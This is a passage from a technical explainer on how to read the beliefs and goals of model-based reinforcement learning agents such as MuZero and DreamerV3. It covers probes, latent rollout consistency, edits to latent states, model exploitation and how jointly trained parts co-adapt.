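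In IRIS, probing the image tokenizer already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and probing the transformer that predicts the future raised it only to 0.85. Zhang suggests that the tokenizer handles where things are and the transformer handles how they change, which a probe that looks at one frame at a time cannot fully evaluate.

The choice of probe also affects the answer. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's position and a nonlinear one scored 0.91. The nonlinear probe shows that the information is there, but a powerful enough probe could compute facts that the model itself never computes. A good vision network could also find the ball's position in the raw pixels, so being able to extract a fact doesn't establish that the agent believes it. A linear probe can compute less on its own, but it can miss facts that the model stores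 in a more complicated form.

A probe's success also depends on which part of the model it reads. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports that, in tests on DreamerV3, probes could reliably recover the quantity of interest only from the probabilities that the encoder assigns to the possible values of z. Probes failed on the value sampled from those probabilities, on the most likely value and on the memory vector h. Someone who had probed only h might have concluded that DreamerV3 did not represent the quantity.

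Even a probe that passes all these checks tests only how the agent represents the current state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this with a planner in CartPole, where the task is to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and balance it by moving the cart. They gave the planner the true simulator as its model, then added noise to the predicted transitions. The planner's record of the current state stayed exact, so the probes still scored perfectly while the reward fell. When they also scrambled the state with an invertible nonlinear function, the linear probe did badly even without noise and the nonlinear probe still scored perfectly, so neither score reflected the damage to the dynamics.

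### Comparing predictions with later encodings

To test the dynamics model, an observer can record what the agent sees and does for ten steps, then start from the first latent state and predict the tenth using only the recorded actions. If the model is accurate, the prediction should match what the encoder produces from the tenth observation. The comparison assumes that the agent represents a situation the same way whether it predicts or observes it, which MuZero's loss does not require.

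de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, made this comparison early on. They trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, the task of driving out of a valley, and plotted the latent states in three dimensions. MuZero had largely recovered the car's position and speed, although no loss asked it to, and it had stretched the space so that situations with similar values lay together. But when the researchers followed one successful drive, the encoded latent states and the predicted ones ran through completely different regions. They saw this repeatedly in different experiments.

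The agents solved the task anyway. de Vries and colleagues also "blindfolded" them, showing them the true state only once every so many steps and making them rely on predictions in between. Every version still solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps, although training had rolled the model out for only three. One version, trained with an extra penalty for predictions that differed from the encodings of later observations, managed up to 200 steps without an observation. These results come from a single run of each version. In MountainCar, that penalty and another that trained a decoder on the predicted states sped up learning but did not improve the final result. Neither penalty helped in CartPole.

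The two paths can therefore disagree even when the agent has no false belief, because the predicted state may hold the right information in a different code that the value head and policy have learned to use. A probe trained on encoded states could misread such a prediction badly, and an observer might then attribute absurd expectations to the agent. Training a second probe on predicted states would avoid this, but that probe would learn to correct the model's consistent errors. If the model always predicted the ball five pixels too far to the left, the second probe would learn to add five pixels, and its readings would not show the error.

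Plots like these can also omit important information, because they usually show the directions in which the latent state varies most. Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, trained a small DreamerV3 and found that its memory vector tracks how often the model's recent predictions had been badly wrong. This signal lay almost entirely outside the 50 directions of greatest variation, so a three-dimensional plot would have shown almost none of it.

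Guei and colleagues used their decoder to inspect predicted states directly. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded predictions were good for the first few steps and blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games they went wrong sooner, especially for small moving objects and the score display. The researchers also projected whole games onto a plane. In the board games, predictions rolled out from the first move still followed the course of the real game. In Atari, only predictions made from five steps earlier did so, which is also the length of MuZero's training rollouts.

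### How MuZero's search tolerates the errors

Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's good play partly to the averaging in its search, which can cancel out errors in individual predictions. For example, if the true value is 0.5 and four predictions are 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, their mean is 0.5.

In Go, the mean over 15 or 30 successive predicted states was much more accurate than a single prediction. In Gomoku, the errors stopped growing at around 0.2. Averaging made no real difference in Pong, but the errors stayed within a narrow range. A constant error like this can be harmless, since overrating all actions equally doesn't change their ranking.

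Formally, the average value of an action is μ + Δ, where μ is its true expected value and Δ is the mean error. If Δ shrinks to zero as the search grows, this type of search is still guaranteed to find the best action eventually. The researchers assume that Δ shrinks to zero, based on their measurements in Go and Gomoku.

The Gomoku search trees included moves onto occupied points and moves played after someone had won, and the decoder produced blurred boards for both. Yet the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end of the game, so these false board predictions probably had no effect on the move the agent chose.

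This tolerance has limits. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent was already close to a perfect score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because the errors had grown too large for averaging to help. MuZero's poor long-range model does little harm in Atari, then, partly because the agent normally searches so little.

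### Faithful models and latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define what it would take for a latent world model to be right about its environment. Let f(s, a) be the state that really follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and let f̂ be the learned dynamics model. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s. The model is faithful if it meets two conditions:

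1. f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action
2. r(s₁) ≠ r(s₂) whenever s₁ and s₂ are different states

The first condition requires that predicting in latent space give the same result as acting in the world and encoding what follows. The second requires that no two states share a latent state. This is stricter than value equivalence, since an agent that merges the red and blue rooms can plan perfectly and still fail the second condition.

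Their measure for the first condition is latent rollout consistency, or LRC:

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ ‖z_H − ẑ_H‖² / Σ ‖z_H − z̄_H‖²

The sums run over test episodes. z_H is the encoder's output after H real steps, ẑ_H is the dynamics model's prediction of it from the start of the episode, and z̄_H is the average of z_H over all episodes. Suppose the latent state is a single number that is 1 after H steps in one episode and 3 in another. Predictions of 1.5 and 2.5 score 1 − 0.5/2, or 75%, while predicting 2 both times scores 0%. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon.

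The researchers trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on CartPole, on Pendulum (swinging up a pole on a fixed pivot) and on Reacher (moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target). One version of each agent learned from images and another from the exact positions and velocities. The test episodes used random actions to cover many states. Because DreamerV3's predictions are random draws, the researchers averaged 500 rollouts for each episode.

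DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from images even though their latent rollouts became inaccurate within a few steps. Nonlinear probes could still read positions from the latent states, with errors mostly between 0 and 7% of those of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. These errors differed little between agents trained on images and agents trained on exact states. Velocity errors were higher, at 3 to 22% of the control's, and the agents trained on images did clearly worse. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so an agent has to infer speed from several.

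To find out how much the missing velocities mattered, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained more CartPole agents that received the true velocities along with the images. They also reduced the input to TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel from three images at a time to one. In the table, a velocity error of 100% equals the control probe's error.

| CartPole agent and input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity decoding error |
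|---|---|---|
| **DreamerV3:** exact state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| Images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| Images and velocities | 37.9% | 8.1% |
| **TD-MPC2:** exact state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| Three images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| Three images and velocities | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| One image | 27.7% | 130.6% |
| One image and velocities | 79.5% | 1.8% |
| **LeWorldModel:** exact state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| Three images | 96.7% | 10.2% |
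| Three images and velocities | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| One image | 79.4% | 130.4% |
| One image and velocities | 99.3% | 1.3% |

Giving TD-MPC2 velocities made its predictions far more consistent but hardly changed its reward. Apparently, it had not needed its dynamics model to be accurate over ten steps to solve the task. Velocities did not help DreamerV3, perhaps because they reached its encoder but not its dynamics predictor.

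LeWorldModel shows the opposite combination. From three images, it scored 96.7% for consistency but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 from exact states. Swinging up the pole takes longer than the 30 steps used to measure consistency, so a model can be accurate over that span and still be no use for planning the whole movement. With one image, the latent state contained no readable velocity, yet consistency was 79.4%. A model can predict its own latent states fairly well even when they leave out something important, which is why the definition needs its second condition.

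Small decoding errors can also matter a great deal, even in probes that most people would call excellent. In another test, LeWorldModel received the exact state scrambled by one or more layers of an invertible function, so no information was missing. The agent solved CartPole with one layer, where the position error was about 0.5%, but failed with two, where the error was a little over 1.5%.

Low consistency doesn't prove that an agent is bad either. When the researchers kept the sabotaged planner's dynamics exact and added noise to its encoder instead, consistency collapsed, but the probes stayed accurate and the reward could remain high. Consistency collapsed because small encoding errors grew over the rollout, while the reward could remain high because the planner started from a new observation at every decision.

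Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model, and don't claim that all latent world models fail in these ways. They tested three kinds of agent on simple, deterministic tasks, which leaves open what happens in random, partly hidden or much larger environments. The comparison between agents also favours LeWorldModel, since half of its training episodes came from the same kind of random policy as the test episodes, while the other two learned from their own play. Their abstract says that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics, but according to their table, LeWorldModel with exact states solved CartPole with 99.9% consistency after 30 steps.

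### High scores with weak models

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the world models of five agents that learn in imagination. They reproduced each agent, froze its finished world model, and trained a new policy in it from scratch with no further contact with the real game. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, DIAMOND's original policy scored 19.7 and its new policy scored −9.6. For STORM, an agent whose world model is a transformer, the score dropped from 18.7 to the minimum of −21. DreamerV3 went from −5.5 to −20.9, though its original policy was already losing. DreamerV3's new policies also did worse than the originals in 23 of the 26 Atari games in a standard benchmark.

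The agents' own policies produced visually consistent games in the frozen models, but when an outside policy played in the same models, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason, and paddles disappeared. Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model may only need to be accurate for behavior close to the current policy's, while new experience keeps correcting it. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training and continuing to train the policies. Two of the five agents got worse and a third showed a weaker effect, so the explanation is at best partly right. Each agent was trained only once.

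There are other ways for an agent to do well with a poor model. DreamerV3's actor chooses actions without using the dynamics predictor, TD-MPC2's constant replanning may keep long-range errors from affecting its behaviour, and the value head and policy may encode expectations separate from the dynamics model's. In each case, it would be wrong to take the agent's score as proof of an accurate dynamics model, or to take a false rollout as an account of what the agent was acting on.

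An agent's score sometimes tracks the quality of its dynamics model. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on a simulated cheetah-running task. Models with larger errors in predicting task-relevant quantities at the planning horizon earned less reward (rank correlation −0.90), but reward-prediction error was small and almost the same in all five. The largest model had the worst dynamics and its performance collapsed, even though its reward predictor was one of the best. This is only a correlation across five related models on one task, but it is a reason not to judge the dynamics model by how well the agent predicts reward.

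### Whether the model knows what an action will do

Even high rollout consistency may not reveal what difference the model expects an action to make, which is the belief that matters most for a choice. Suppose the test episodes start anywhere along a 100-metre track and each action moves the agent one metre left or right. A model that always predicted no movement would be wrong about every action, but its one-step consistency would be above 99% because nearly all of the variation comes from where the episodes start. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider guard against this by also reporting the score from predicting no change.

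Vakalis measures the effect of actions directly. It applies several different pushes to the cheetah's joints from the same starting point, in both the simulator and the model, and a probe reads the body's speed five steps later. Before judging the model's predictions, Vakalis checks that the probe can recover the current speed from encoded states and detect the real effects of the pushes in later observations. If either check fails, a bad result might come from the probe rather than the model.

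Three LeWorldModel networks passed both checks, though the second only modestly (R² of 0.13 to 0.20). Their predicted effects scored between −6.33 and −3.36, far worse than predicting that the pushes had no effect. The predicted change in the latent state as a whole closely resembled the real one, so a general measure of prediction error would have looked fine. But the part that concerned speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice its size.

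The failure did not occur in every case. Five networks of another design, PreJEPA, did about as well as predicting no effect. On a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, one LeWorldModel network scored below zero and two scored around 0.3. In all of these cases, though, the same probe's readings were less accurate for predicted outcomes than for real ones.

The dynamics model of the agent that ran past the coin could be wrong about what turning back would achieve, even if a probe found the coin's position in the latent state and a rollout looked convincing. To check, an observer would have to roll out both turning back and running on from the same state, then compare the predicted difference in outcomes with the real one.

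### Changing the latent state

The methods described so far don't show whether the agent uses the information the observer has found. To test this, researchers change the latent state and see what else changes.

Zhang moved IRIS's internal states along the direction that the linear probe used to read the ball's position. Larger shifts produced larger changes in the predicted next tokens, with a correlation of at least 0.96, which Zhang takes as confirmation that the model uses this information. This evidence is weaker than it seems because a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and the experiment did not include random directions for comparison. It also measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

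Aadithiyan compared removing the signal for recent surprises from DreamerV3's memory with making 50 random edits. Removing the signal lowered the probe's reading more than any random edit did. Some immediate drop was inevitable because the probe reads the direction that was removed. The effect also lasted into later steps and wore off at about the rate at which old surprises seem to fade from the model's memory, which is stronger evidence. But the edit did not clearly change the error of the next prediction in any of five training runs, so the model's short-term predictions don't seem to depend on the signal.

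A more demanding test edits the latent state once and then lets the model predict without further edits. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *RolloutFaith* on DreamerV3, DIAMOND and STORM. They used Cartpole, the Minecraft-like game Crafter, and CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. In CoinRun they scored the predicted terrain, not the coin. Each model first predicted four steps without observations. They then replaced an internal state with the one the model would have computed from the real observation at that step, and let it predict eight more steps.

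This replacement improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and game, so the edited states influence what the models predict. In five of the nine, the benefit shrank as the rollout continued. In one CoinRun example with STORM, the replacement raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the replacement.

Edits based on probes did much worse. For DIAMOND in Crafter, inserting the real state improved the next eight predictions by an average of 10.8 percentage points, while working backwards from a probe to the state it should have read improved them by 0.2 points. For DreamerV3 in CoinRun, the figures were 1.2 and −0.1. Yao and colleagues found that edits learned from examples were sometimes too small and sometimes pointed the wrong way, and many that worked on the levels used to choose them did worse on new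 levels. So being able to read a fact with a probe does not necessarily mean we know how to change it. If editing the coin's position doesn't change what the agent does, the agent may be ignoring the coin, or the edit may have failed.

The same study tested which part of DreamerV3's latent state preserves a correction. The researchers edited the distribution for z, then later reset either z or the memory vector h to what it would have been without the edit. Resetting z left most of the effect in place, but resetting h removed it. A mistaken expectation that has lasted several steps may therefore sit mainly in h, in which case correcting only the current z would not remove it.

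These experiments measure how edits change the model's predictions, but DreamerV3's actor reads the latent state without rolling it forward and might not respond to the same edits. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) studied behaviour by searching for circuits, small sets of connections that can do a job alone. They found that as little as 0.16% of the agent's parameters could preserve its full performance on tasks that require memory. If so few parameters are enough, a probe of the complete network could easily recover facts that the agent's behaviour does not depend on.

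Sobotka and colleagues also used the circuits to edit the agent's behaviour, succeeding 90% of the time on average. This is stronger evidence of use than any probe score, but it doesn't separate belief from desire, because an edit could make the agent turn left by changing what it remembers or by changing what it does with the memory. An observer could begin to distinguish the two by decoding the agent's latent rollouts before and after the edit to check whether its predictions changed along with its behaviour.

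## How joint training ties the parts together

A probe reads one part of a trained agent while the rest stays fixed, but joint training ties the parts together in four ways. The parts share a latent space, so each learns a representation that suits the others. The policy determines which situations the agent visits, and therefore what the world model learns about. The agent computes some of its training targets from its own predictions. Finally, the policy learns to take whatever actions the world model rates highly, including those it overrates. The parts therefore co-adapt, adjusting to each other until each works only with the others as they are.

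### A code that only the agent's own parts can read

Suppose an agent's latent state holds two numbers, the distance to the coin followed by the distance to the wall, and its reward predictor outputs 1 when the first number is 0. Then suppose we swap the numbers throughout the agent, so that the encoder and dynamics model use the new order and the reward predictor outputs 1 when the second number is 0. The agent still makes the same predictions and seeks the coin. But if an observer moved the original reward predictor into the altered agent, it would output 1 at the wall, and the agent would seem to want to reach the wall instead.

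The same argument works for any function T that turns latent states into other latent states and has an inverse, T⁻¹. Write enc for the encoder, dyn for the dynamics model, and rew, val and pol for the reward, value and policy outputs. The altered parts are

enc′(o) = T(enc(o))

dyn′(z, a) = T(dyn(T⁻¹(z), a))

rew′(z, a) = rew(T⁻¹(z), a)

val′(z) = val(T⁻¹(z)) and pol′(z) = pol(T⁻¹(z))

Where the original agent starts from z, the altered one starts from T(z). Each step of a latent rollout preserves this relation, because

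dyn′(T(z), a) = T(dyn(T⁻¹(T(z)), a)) = T(dyn(z, a))

The three outputs first undo T, so they give the same numbers as before at every step. A search that uses those numbers explores the same branches, and the agent takes the same actions.

MuZero's predictions fit their targets equally well in either version. As Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, MuZero's loss does not apply to the latent states themselves. Only the penalty on large weights and the limits on what each network can easily compute favour some codes over others. Losses that do apply to latent states rule out some codes but leave others possible. LeWorldModel's loss depends on the distances between latent states and on the overall shape of their distribution, and the target shape is the same after any rotation. In DreamerV3, an engineer could rename the possible values of z,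 as long as every part that reads or predicts z used the new names.

The weights of a reward predictor or value head therefore have no meaning apart from the encoder. Together, the encoder and reward predictor turn an observation into a predicted reward, and T cancels out between them, so an observer can show the agent a picture of the coin and read off the score whatever the coordinates. But the observer can't rely on an old probe after the encoder has trained further.

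### Experience that the policy chooses

An agent that always runs right collects plenty of data about running right and very little about turning back. He and colleagues measured what this does to MuZero's model. They picked real states and sequences of actions, and compared the discounted rewards that the model predicted with those that the environment would have paid:

error = | Σ γᵏrₖ − Σ γᵏr̂ₖ |

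When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. The longest tests ran for ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, and for five in Breakout. MuZero had trained on rollouts of the same lengths, so its model fell short of value equivalence even for the policy that had supplied its data.

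He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later policies, and the errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. A longer search in a model won't find a better policy if the model doesn't assign it a higher value.

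In the next experiment, the researchers removed the policy prior from MuZero's search by giving every action the same prior probability. They also replaced the value head's estimates with random play inside the model, so the results would depend only on the model. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search in the true simulator. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. With the prior restored, search gave a limited improvement over the policy output in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and none in Breakout.

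The prior seems to help partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate. Early in training on Cart Pole, searches with the prior stayed closer to the agent's favoured actions than searches without it, and the model's value errors along those paths were smaller. He et al. studied only plain MuZero in deterministic environments, and they caution that agents trained with additional losses may behave differently.

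The agent that ran past the coin has rarely turned back, so rolling out "turn back" in its world model is likely to give a poor prediction. If the prediction is false, the error might be a result of the agent's habit of running right rather than the cause of that habit.

### Parts that agree because they learned from each other

An observer can check whether an agent's value head and its model agree. Starting from a state s, roll the model forward k steps under the agent's policy and total the predicted rewards and the final value, as MuZero's search does for each path:

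vᵏ(s) = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r̂ₖ + γᵏv̂(ŝₖ)

The gap is the difference between this total and the value head's direct estimate:

gapₖ(s) = | v̂(s) − vᵏ(s) |

If the model or the policy is random, vᵏ is an average over rollouts. In the risky jump, the ledge is worth 0.45 according to the value head and 0.9 according to the dynamics model, so the gap is 0.45.

In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021) used the spread of these estimates over several values of k as a sign that an agent is in a situation it hasn't learned to handle. With the true model and the true values, every estimate would be the same, so a large spread means that the model, the value head or both are wrong. They tested the idea on Muesli, an agent with a model like MuZero's, in five video games with automatically generated levels. The spread was always low on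 levels the agent had trained on and higher on levels it hadn't seen. As the number of training levels grew, the spread on unseen levels shrank and the agent's scores there improved.

A large gap is therefore a useful warning, although it doesn't identify the faulty part. A small gap is much weaker evidence, because two wrong parts can agree. Farquhar and colleagues call a model and value function self-consistent if the values satisfy the Bellman equation inside the model. The true pair is self-consistent, but so is a pair that predicts zero reward and zero value everywhere. An agent with the wrong goal can also be self-consistent. Suppose the reward predictor gives 1 for touching the wall, and the value head gives 0.9 two steps from that reward and 0.81 three steps from it, with a discount of 0.9. The two parts agree, but both are wrong if only the coin gives reward.

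Agreement can also hide errors that cancel out in an average. Voelcker and colleagues' analysis of random jumps included a value head that rated a good platform and a bad one at 0.5 each. Ignoring the discount, a rollout from the ledge would give 0.5, the ledge's correct value, so the gap there would be zero even though both platform values were wrong.

Some training methods directly produce agreement between the world model and the value head. Filos and colleagues note that the original Dreamer learned its values only from rollouts of its model, which pushed the values towards consistency with that model. In such an agent, a small gap between the two mostly confirms that the critic's training worked. DreamerV3's critic also learns from real rewards in recorded episodes, so a small gap there is slightly more informative.

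Farquhar and colleagues trained the model and the value head together to agree in imagined rollouts, alongside ordinary training on real data. When this training could change every term in the equation relating the two, performance fell in Atari and the puzzle game Sokoban. They suspect that the networks drifted towards trivial solutions, such as predicting no rewards. A version that treated the rollout's total as a fixed target did better, and learned faster than the baseline in all but one of the environments in that comparison.

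They also tested how errors spread by starting the reward predictor with deliberately noisy estimates in small random worlds. The bad rewards damaged only the values when planning updates changed only the value function, but when the updates also changed the model, the bad rewards corrupted the predicted transitions too, which damaged the values further. The benefit of the joint updates fell off faster as the noise increased. In an agent trained this way, a wrong prediction about where a jump leads could come from the reward predictor.

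### A policy that finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a model predicts the returns of a hundred routes and badly overestimates one of them. A random choice would probably land on a different route, but a policy that looks for the highest predicted return will choose the overestimated one. Researchers call this model exploitation.

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy for a battle game with two teams of five heroes and 206 units in all. The policy trained only inside a learned model, in imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps, compared with DreamerV3's 16. Kieto then tested it in real games against a fixed opponent. In two training runs, the policy climbed to about 30 wins in 60 games and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, and the two runs needed nine resets in total.

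None of Kieto's measurements inside the model tracked the collapse. Predicted reward correlated with real wins at only 0.23 in the slower run, and no other internal measure exceeded 0.37 in either direction. By contrast, kills and deaths in real games correlated with wins at 0.84 and 0.82. The policy was learning to stop fighting because the model overestimated how much experience a hero could earn in safety and the reward function penalised deaths, which made avoiding fights look rewarding in imagination.

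The agent's reward function was the same before and after the collapse. The policy had found a course of action that scored well under that function in the model but badly in the real game. Someone watching the real games might have concluded that the agent had come to value safety above winning. Model exploitation can therefore make a false belief look like a change of desire, and reading only the policy would not expose the mistake.

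Kieto exposed the model's errors by starting the model and the real game from the same state, giving both the same actions, and comparing the results. On games from its original training data, the model predicted about the right number of falling towers. On the final policy's games, it predicted 1.79 times as many as actually fell. Its errors in predicting hero and tower health after 200 steps were larger than if it had predicted no change. Continuous retraining on the policy's recent games reduced the overestimate of tower falls to 1.16 times the actual number.

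To measure how much the repair helped, Kieto froze the old and new models and trained a policy twice in each, always from the same starting policy, which won 53% of its games. Training in the old model lowered the win rate to 49.0%, while training in the new one raised it to 58.2%. The full system, which also penalised the policy for diverging from the version that had done best in real games and removed the penalty for deaths, won 70.2%.

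The final policy still had habits that matched the model's errors. Heroes died less than half as often in the model as in real games, where the policy lost 3.3 heroes for every enemy it killed. Kieto presents the connection as an inference, since nobody has yet made the model deadlier and checked whether the policy becomes more careful. An earlier version of the policy also played in much the same style. The evidence comes from one game and one opponent, and the policy won only from one side of the map. When the opponent played against itself, it never won from the other side either.

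A mathematical result suggests that the problem is general. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it reverses the order of two policies. With J for the true expected return and Ĵ for the return in the model, that means

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Suppose the agent's available policies include some policy and all sufficiently small variations on it. Then a learned model either ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the environment, ranks every policy exactly as the environment does, or falls under a trivial exception in which the model or the environment rates all policies equally. The idea behind the proof is that if a small change to a policy raises the return in the model and lowers it in the environment, the two rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If no such change exists, the two rankings are the same. Restricting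 the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid this result. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

Many of these reversals may be too small to matter. For rewards between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. No reversal can exceed ε on both sides as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

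H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. MuZero's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, so the same guarantee would require a δ of roughly 0.00001. This is a worst-case bound, so a typical model with larger errors may do much less harm than the bound allows.

The same work shows that whenever a false model reverses an agent's preference between two policies, some reward function causes the same reversal under the true dynamics. That function rewards each action in each state according to how much more often π′ takes it there than π does. An observer who knows only which of the two policies the agent prefers therefore can't tell a false belief about the dynamics from a wrong desire. But some reversals caused by a wrong reward can't be produced by a false model. If the intended reward is 1 for pressing the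 left button, wherever the agent is, no mistake about where the button leads could make pressing the right one look better, so a preference for the right button would have to come from something other than the dynamics model.

A short prediction horizon can limit how much an agent exploits errors in its model. The agent in *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans by adjusting its actions to raise the return that its model predicts. On a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed little across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The researchers credit the short horizon and suggest that replanning at every step may also help. They compared predicted and actual returns on only this task.

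### An actor that forgot while its world model remembered

*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) is the clearest example of diagnosing the parts separately. Nijjer trained a small DreamerV3 agent, with 17 million parameters in its world model and 1.8 million in its actor, on four grid-world tasks in sequence: opening a door with a key, getting through a gap in a wall, avoiding lava, and passing from one room to another. The agent acted only in the current task, but its world model also kept training on stored experience from all the earlier tasks.

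After the fourth task, the agent still did well on three of the four. On the wall-crossing task, its average return had fallen to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, below the pass mark of 0.6. These low returns could mean that the agent had forgotten how the task worked, had stopped expecting a reward for it, or had lost only the behaviour.

Nijjer had expected the reward predictor to be at fault, and tested this by comparing its average output at moments of real success with its output at moments without reward. The difference was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times what it had been when the agent first learned the task, so the reward predictor had forgotten essentially nothing. It also worked on the failing actor's recent episodes, where it predicted no false rewards for failures. The continue predictor still distinguished the end of an episode from other moments almost perfectly.

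The critic's average estimate for situations from old tasks stayed high, rising from 0.84 to 0.91. Nijjer counts this as retained knowledge. This result is more ambiguous than the others, because a critic is supposed to estimate how well the current actor will do. If the actor now fails at a task, a high estimate may partly be overestimation.

These readings located the main fault in the actor, which no longer pursued success reliably even though the world model still recognised it. But two further tests showed how much the parts depend on each other. In one, Nijjer let the agent learn a single task, froze its actor, and then trained the world model on a second task without replaying the first. The actor's return on the first task fell to 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07, because the latent states it received had changed and the frozen actor could not adapt to them. Without replay, the world model had probably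 also lost information about the first task.

The code also drifted when the agent did replay old experience. Nijjer re-encoded situations from the wall-crossing task with the final encoder and measured how strongly the old action preferences survived. The margin for this task was −0.25, compared with 4.5 and 2.7 for two tasks the agent had retained better. The reward predictor could adjust to this drift because it kept training on old episodes.

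In the other test, Nijjer froze the world model after the first task and kept training the actor. The agent never learned the second task, because its actor trained only on imagined rollouts and the frozen model could generate rollouts of only the first task. Nijjer stopped this test early, after a single run.

If the world model had kept what mattered, the actor should have been able to relearn the forgotten task without any new experience. Nijjer froze the complete world model at the end of each four-task run and retrained the actor on imagined rollouts from that task. Dreamer's normal reinforcement learning failed in all three runs. One actor reached a return of 0.84 and then fell back to 0.38, another dropped to zero and got worse at a different task, and the third never exceeded 0.57.

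Imitation succeeded in all three runs. The current actor generated imagined attempts, the frozen reward predictor and critic scored them, and the actor learned to copy the best quarter. Its return rose from 0.38 to 0.85, from 0.66 to 0.92 and from 0.66 to 0.85, in at most 7,500 updates. This is stronger evidence than the probes because it shows that the reward predictor and critic held enough information to restore the behaviour. It is still unclear why reinforcement learning failed with the same model. Nijjer suggests, but has not tested, that the critic's overestimates of the value of imagined situations may have misled the actor.

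Grading imagined attempts required combining the reward, value and continue predictions correctly. On the lava task, 99.7% of imagined attempts ended within the 15-step rollout, but the first grading rule kept counting rewards and values after the ending. The model had never trained on latent states from beyond the end of an episode, so the critic's outputs there were meaningless. As a result, between 10% and 38% of the attempts that the actor copied walked into lava. Nijjer's final rule multiplies each predicted reward and the closing value by the continue predictor's probability that the attempt is still going. It also ranks attempts that reach a reward above those that are only predicted to lead to one. Anyone who reads a critic needs to take the same precaution, because its score for an imagined state may be meaningless if the episode is already over.

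When Nijjer added this kind of imitation throughout training, the agent retained all four tasks in all three runs, and later all eight tasks of a longer sequence. But the experiments were small, with simple grid worlds, a small network, three runs for each main comparison, and one task order for each sequence length. Larger agents may forget in other ways.

### Training the world model first

Engineers can make the parts less dependent on each other by training them in stages. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* with Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from recordings of people playing. They first trained an encoder and decoder to compress and reconstruct video frames. They then froze both and, without using rewards, trained a dynamics model to predict the compressed frames that follow from a player's actions.

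Dreamer 4's second training stage added policy and reward outputs and trained them on the recordings, while the dynamics model continued to learn from video. The dynamics model was frozen only in the last stage, when the policy was improved through reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts, together with a new value head. Dreamer 4 is therefore only partly an example of training the world model first and then freezing it, because the reward and policy losses could still change the dynamics model in the second stage.

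The design keeps the coordinates of the compressed frames fixed throughout training, so a probe that reads a coin's position from those frames should stay valid as the rest of the agent learns. But the reward predictor reads the dynamics network's internal states, and how those states encode information can change until the last stage.

Hafner and colleagues also limited how much goals could influence Dreamer 4's predictions. The model receives a label for its current task, such as collecting a log. Its policy and reward outputs can use the label, but the part of the network that predicts the next frame has no access to it. TD-MPC2's dynamics model does have access to its task label.

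To help the policy, the researchers drew half of their training sequences from recordings in which a player completed one of the tasks. They trained the dynamics model only on the other half, which they drew at random, because a model that saw too many successes might make optimistic predictions. If the data included only successful jumps, for example, someone's choice of goals would give the model a false belief that jumps always succeed.

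Dreamer 4's parts are still tied together in other ways. Its value head learns from predicted rewards and its own estimates, and its policy can exploit errors in the frozen model. A penalty for departing from the policy learned from people reduces that risk, and is similar to the penalty in Kieto's system.

Freezing the dynamics network seems to reduce performance only slightly. Hafner and colleagues report that training the whole network in the last stage brought small additional benefits but required more computation. They also had to keep applying the earlier losses to preserve the network's other functions.

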